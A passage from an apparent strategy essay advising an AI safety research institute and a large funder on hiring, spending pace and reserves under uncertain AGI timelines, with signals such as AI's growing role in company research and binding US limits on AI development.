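The institute can adapt to these changes only slowly, because a theorist needs more than a month to become a good engineer. It makes more sense to adjust when hiring and when projects finish than to reassign everyone after each forecast. If the handover argument is even partly right, keeping one theorist also prepares the institute for late AGI without giving up much, since a foundational programme takes years to rebuild after its last member leaves.

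The institute should watch how AI contributes to research inside the companies. METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's work mainly as an assistant, but it also warned of "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express. If a later assessment found AI running whole research projects at Anthropic, or an outside study found a similar doubling of progress at a second company, the institute should hire next for empirical work. If Anthropic's pace fell back towards its old rate during 2027, the institute could hire another theorist.

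The institute should also track whether anybody uses its results. Empirical work loses most of its advantage if no AI company tries the methods within a year or two. In that case, the institute may achieve more by sending a researcher to work with a company for six months than by writing another paper.

### A funder

A large funder can support work for several dates at once, so it has less reason than an individual to bet on one, but it must still decide how quickly to spend. Suppose it holds back $10 million from January 2027 until the end of 2035. At 10% growth a year, the money would become about $24 million, but on the invented forecast there is only a 40% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then. If the money is useless after AGI, holding it back is worth $9.4 million on average, slightly less than the $10 million available now. At 25% growth, the average is nearly $30 million. Forethought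 says the effective altruism movement has grown at these rates, but a funder shouldn't expect 25% a year from ordinary investments.

Some of the money may be more useful shortly before AGI than it is today. Forethought points out that once AI can do a particular job, a funder could pay for as much AI labour as it likes without having to find and train people. This is a reason to keep a reserve that can be spent within weeks, and to arrange well in advance for access to models and for people to check the models' work. The reserve is less useful if takeoff is very fast or AI companies keep their best models to themselves.

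For projects aimed at early AGI, starting quickly matters more than finding ideal founders. Waiting two years for a better team does little harm if AGI is fifteen years away, but could make the project too late to be useful if AGI is three years away. For slow research, the funder can promise several years of support and release the money in stages. Coefficient Giving has attached similar conditions to part of its grant to Resolution.

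The funder should review the balance when it sees one of these changes:

- It starts turning away excellent applicants for lack of money. The field is then no longer short mainly of people, and the funder should spend faster.
- AI agents begin to produce research that independent experts would accept. It should then start spending the reserve on AI labour for safety work.
- The United States passes a binding limit on the pace of AI development, or reaches an agreement with China. Slow research then becomes a better investment. An announcement by one company deserves much less weight unless outside inspectors can confirm it.
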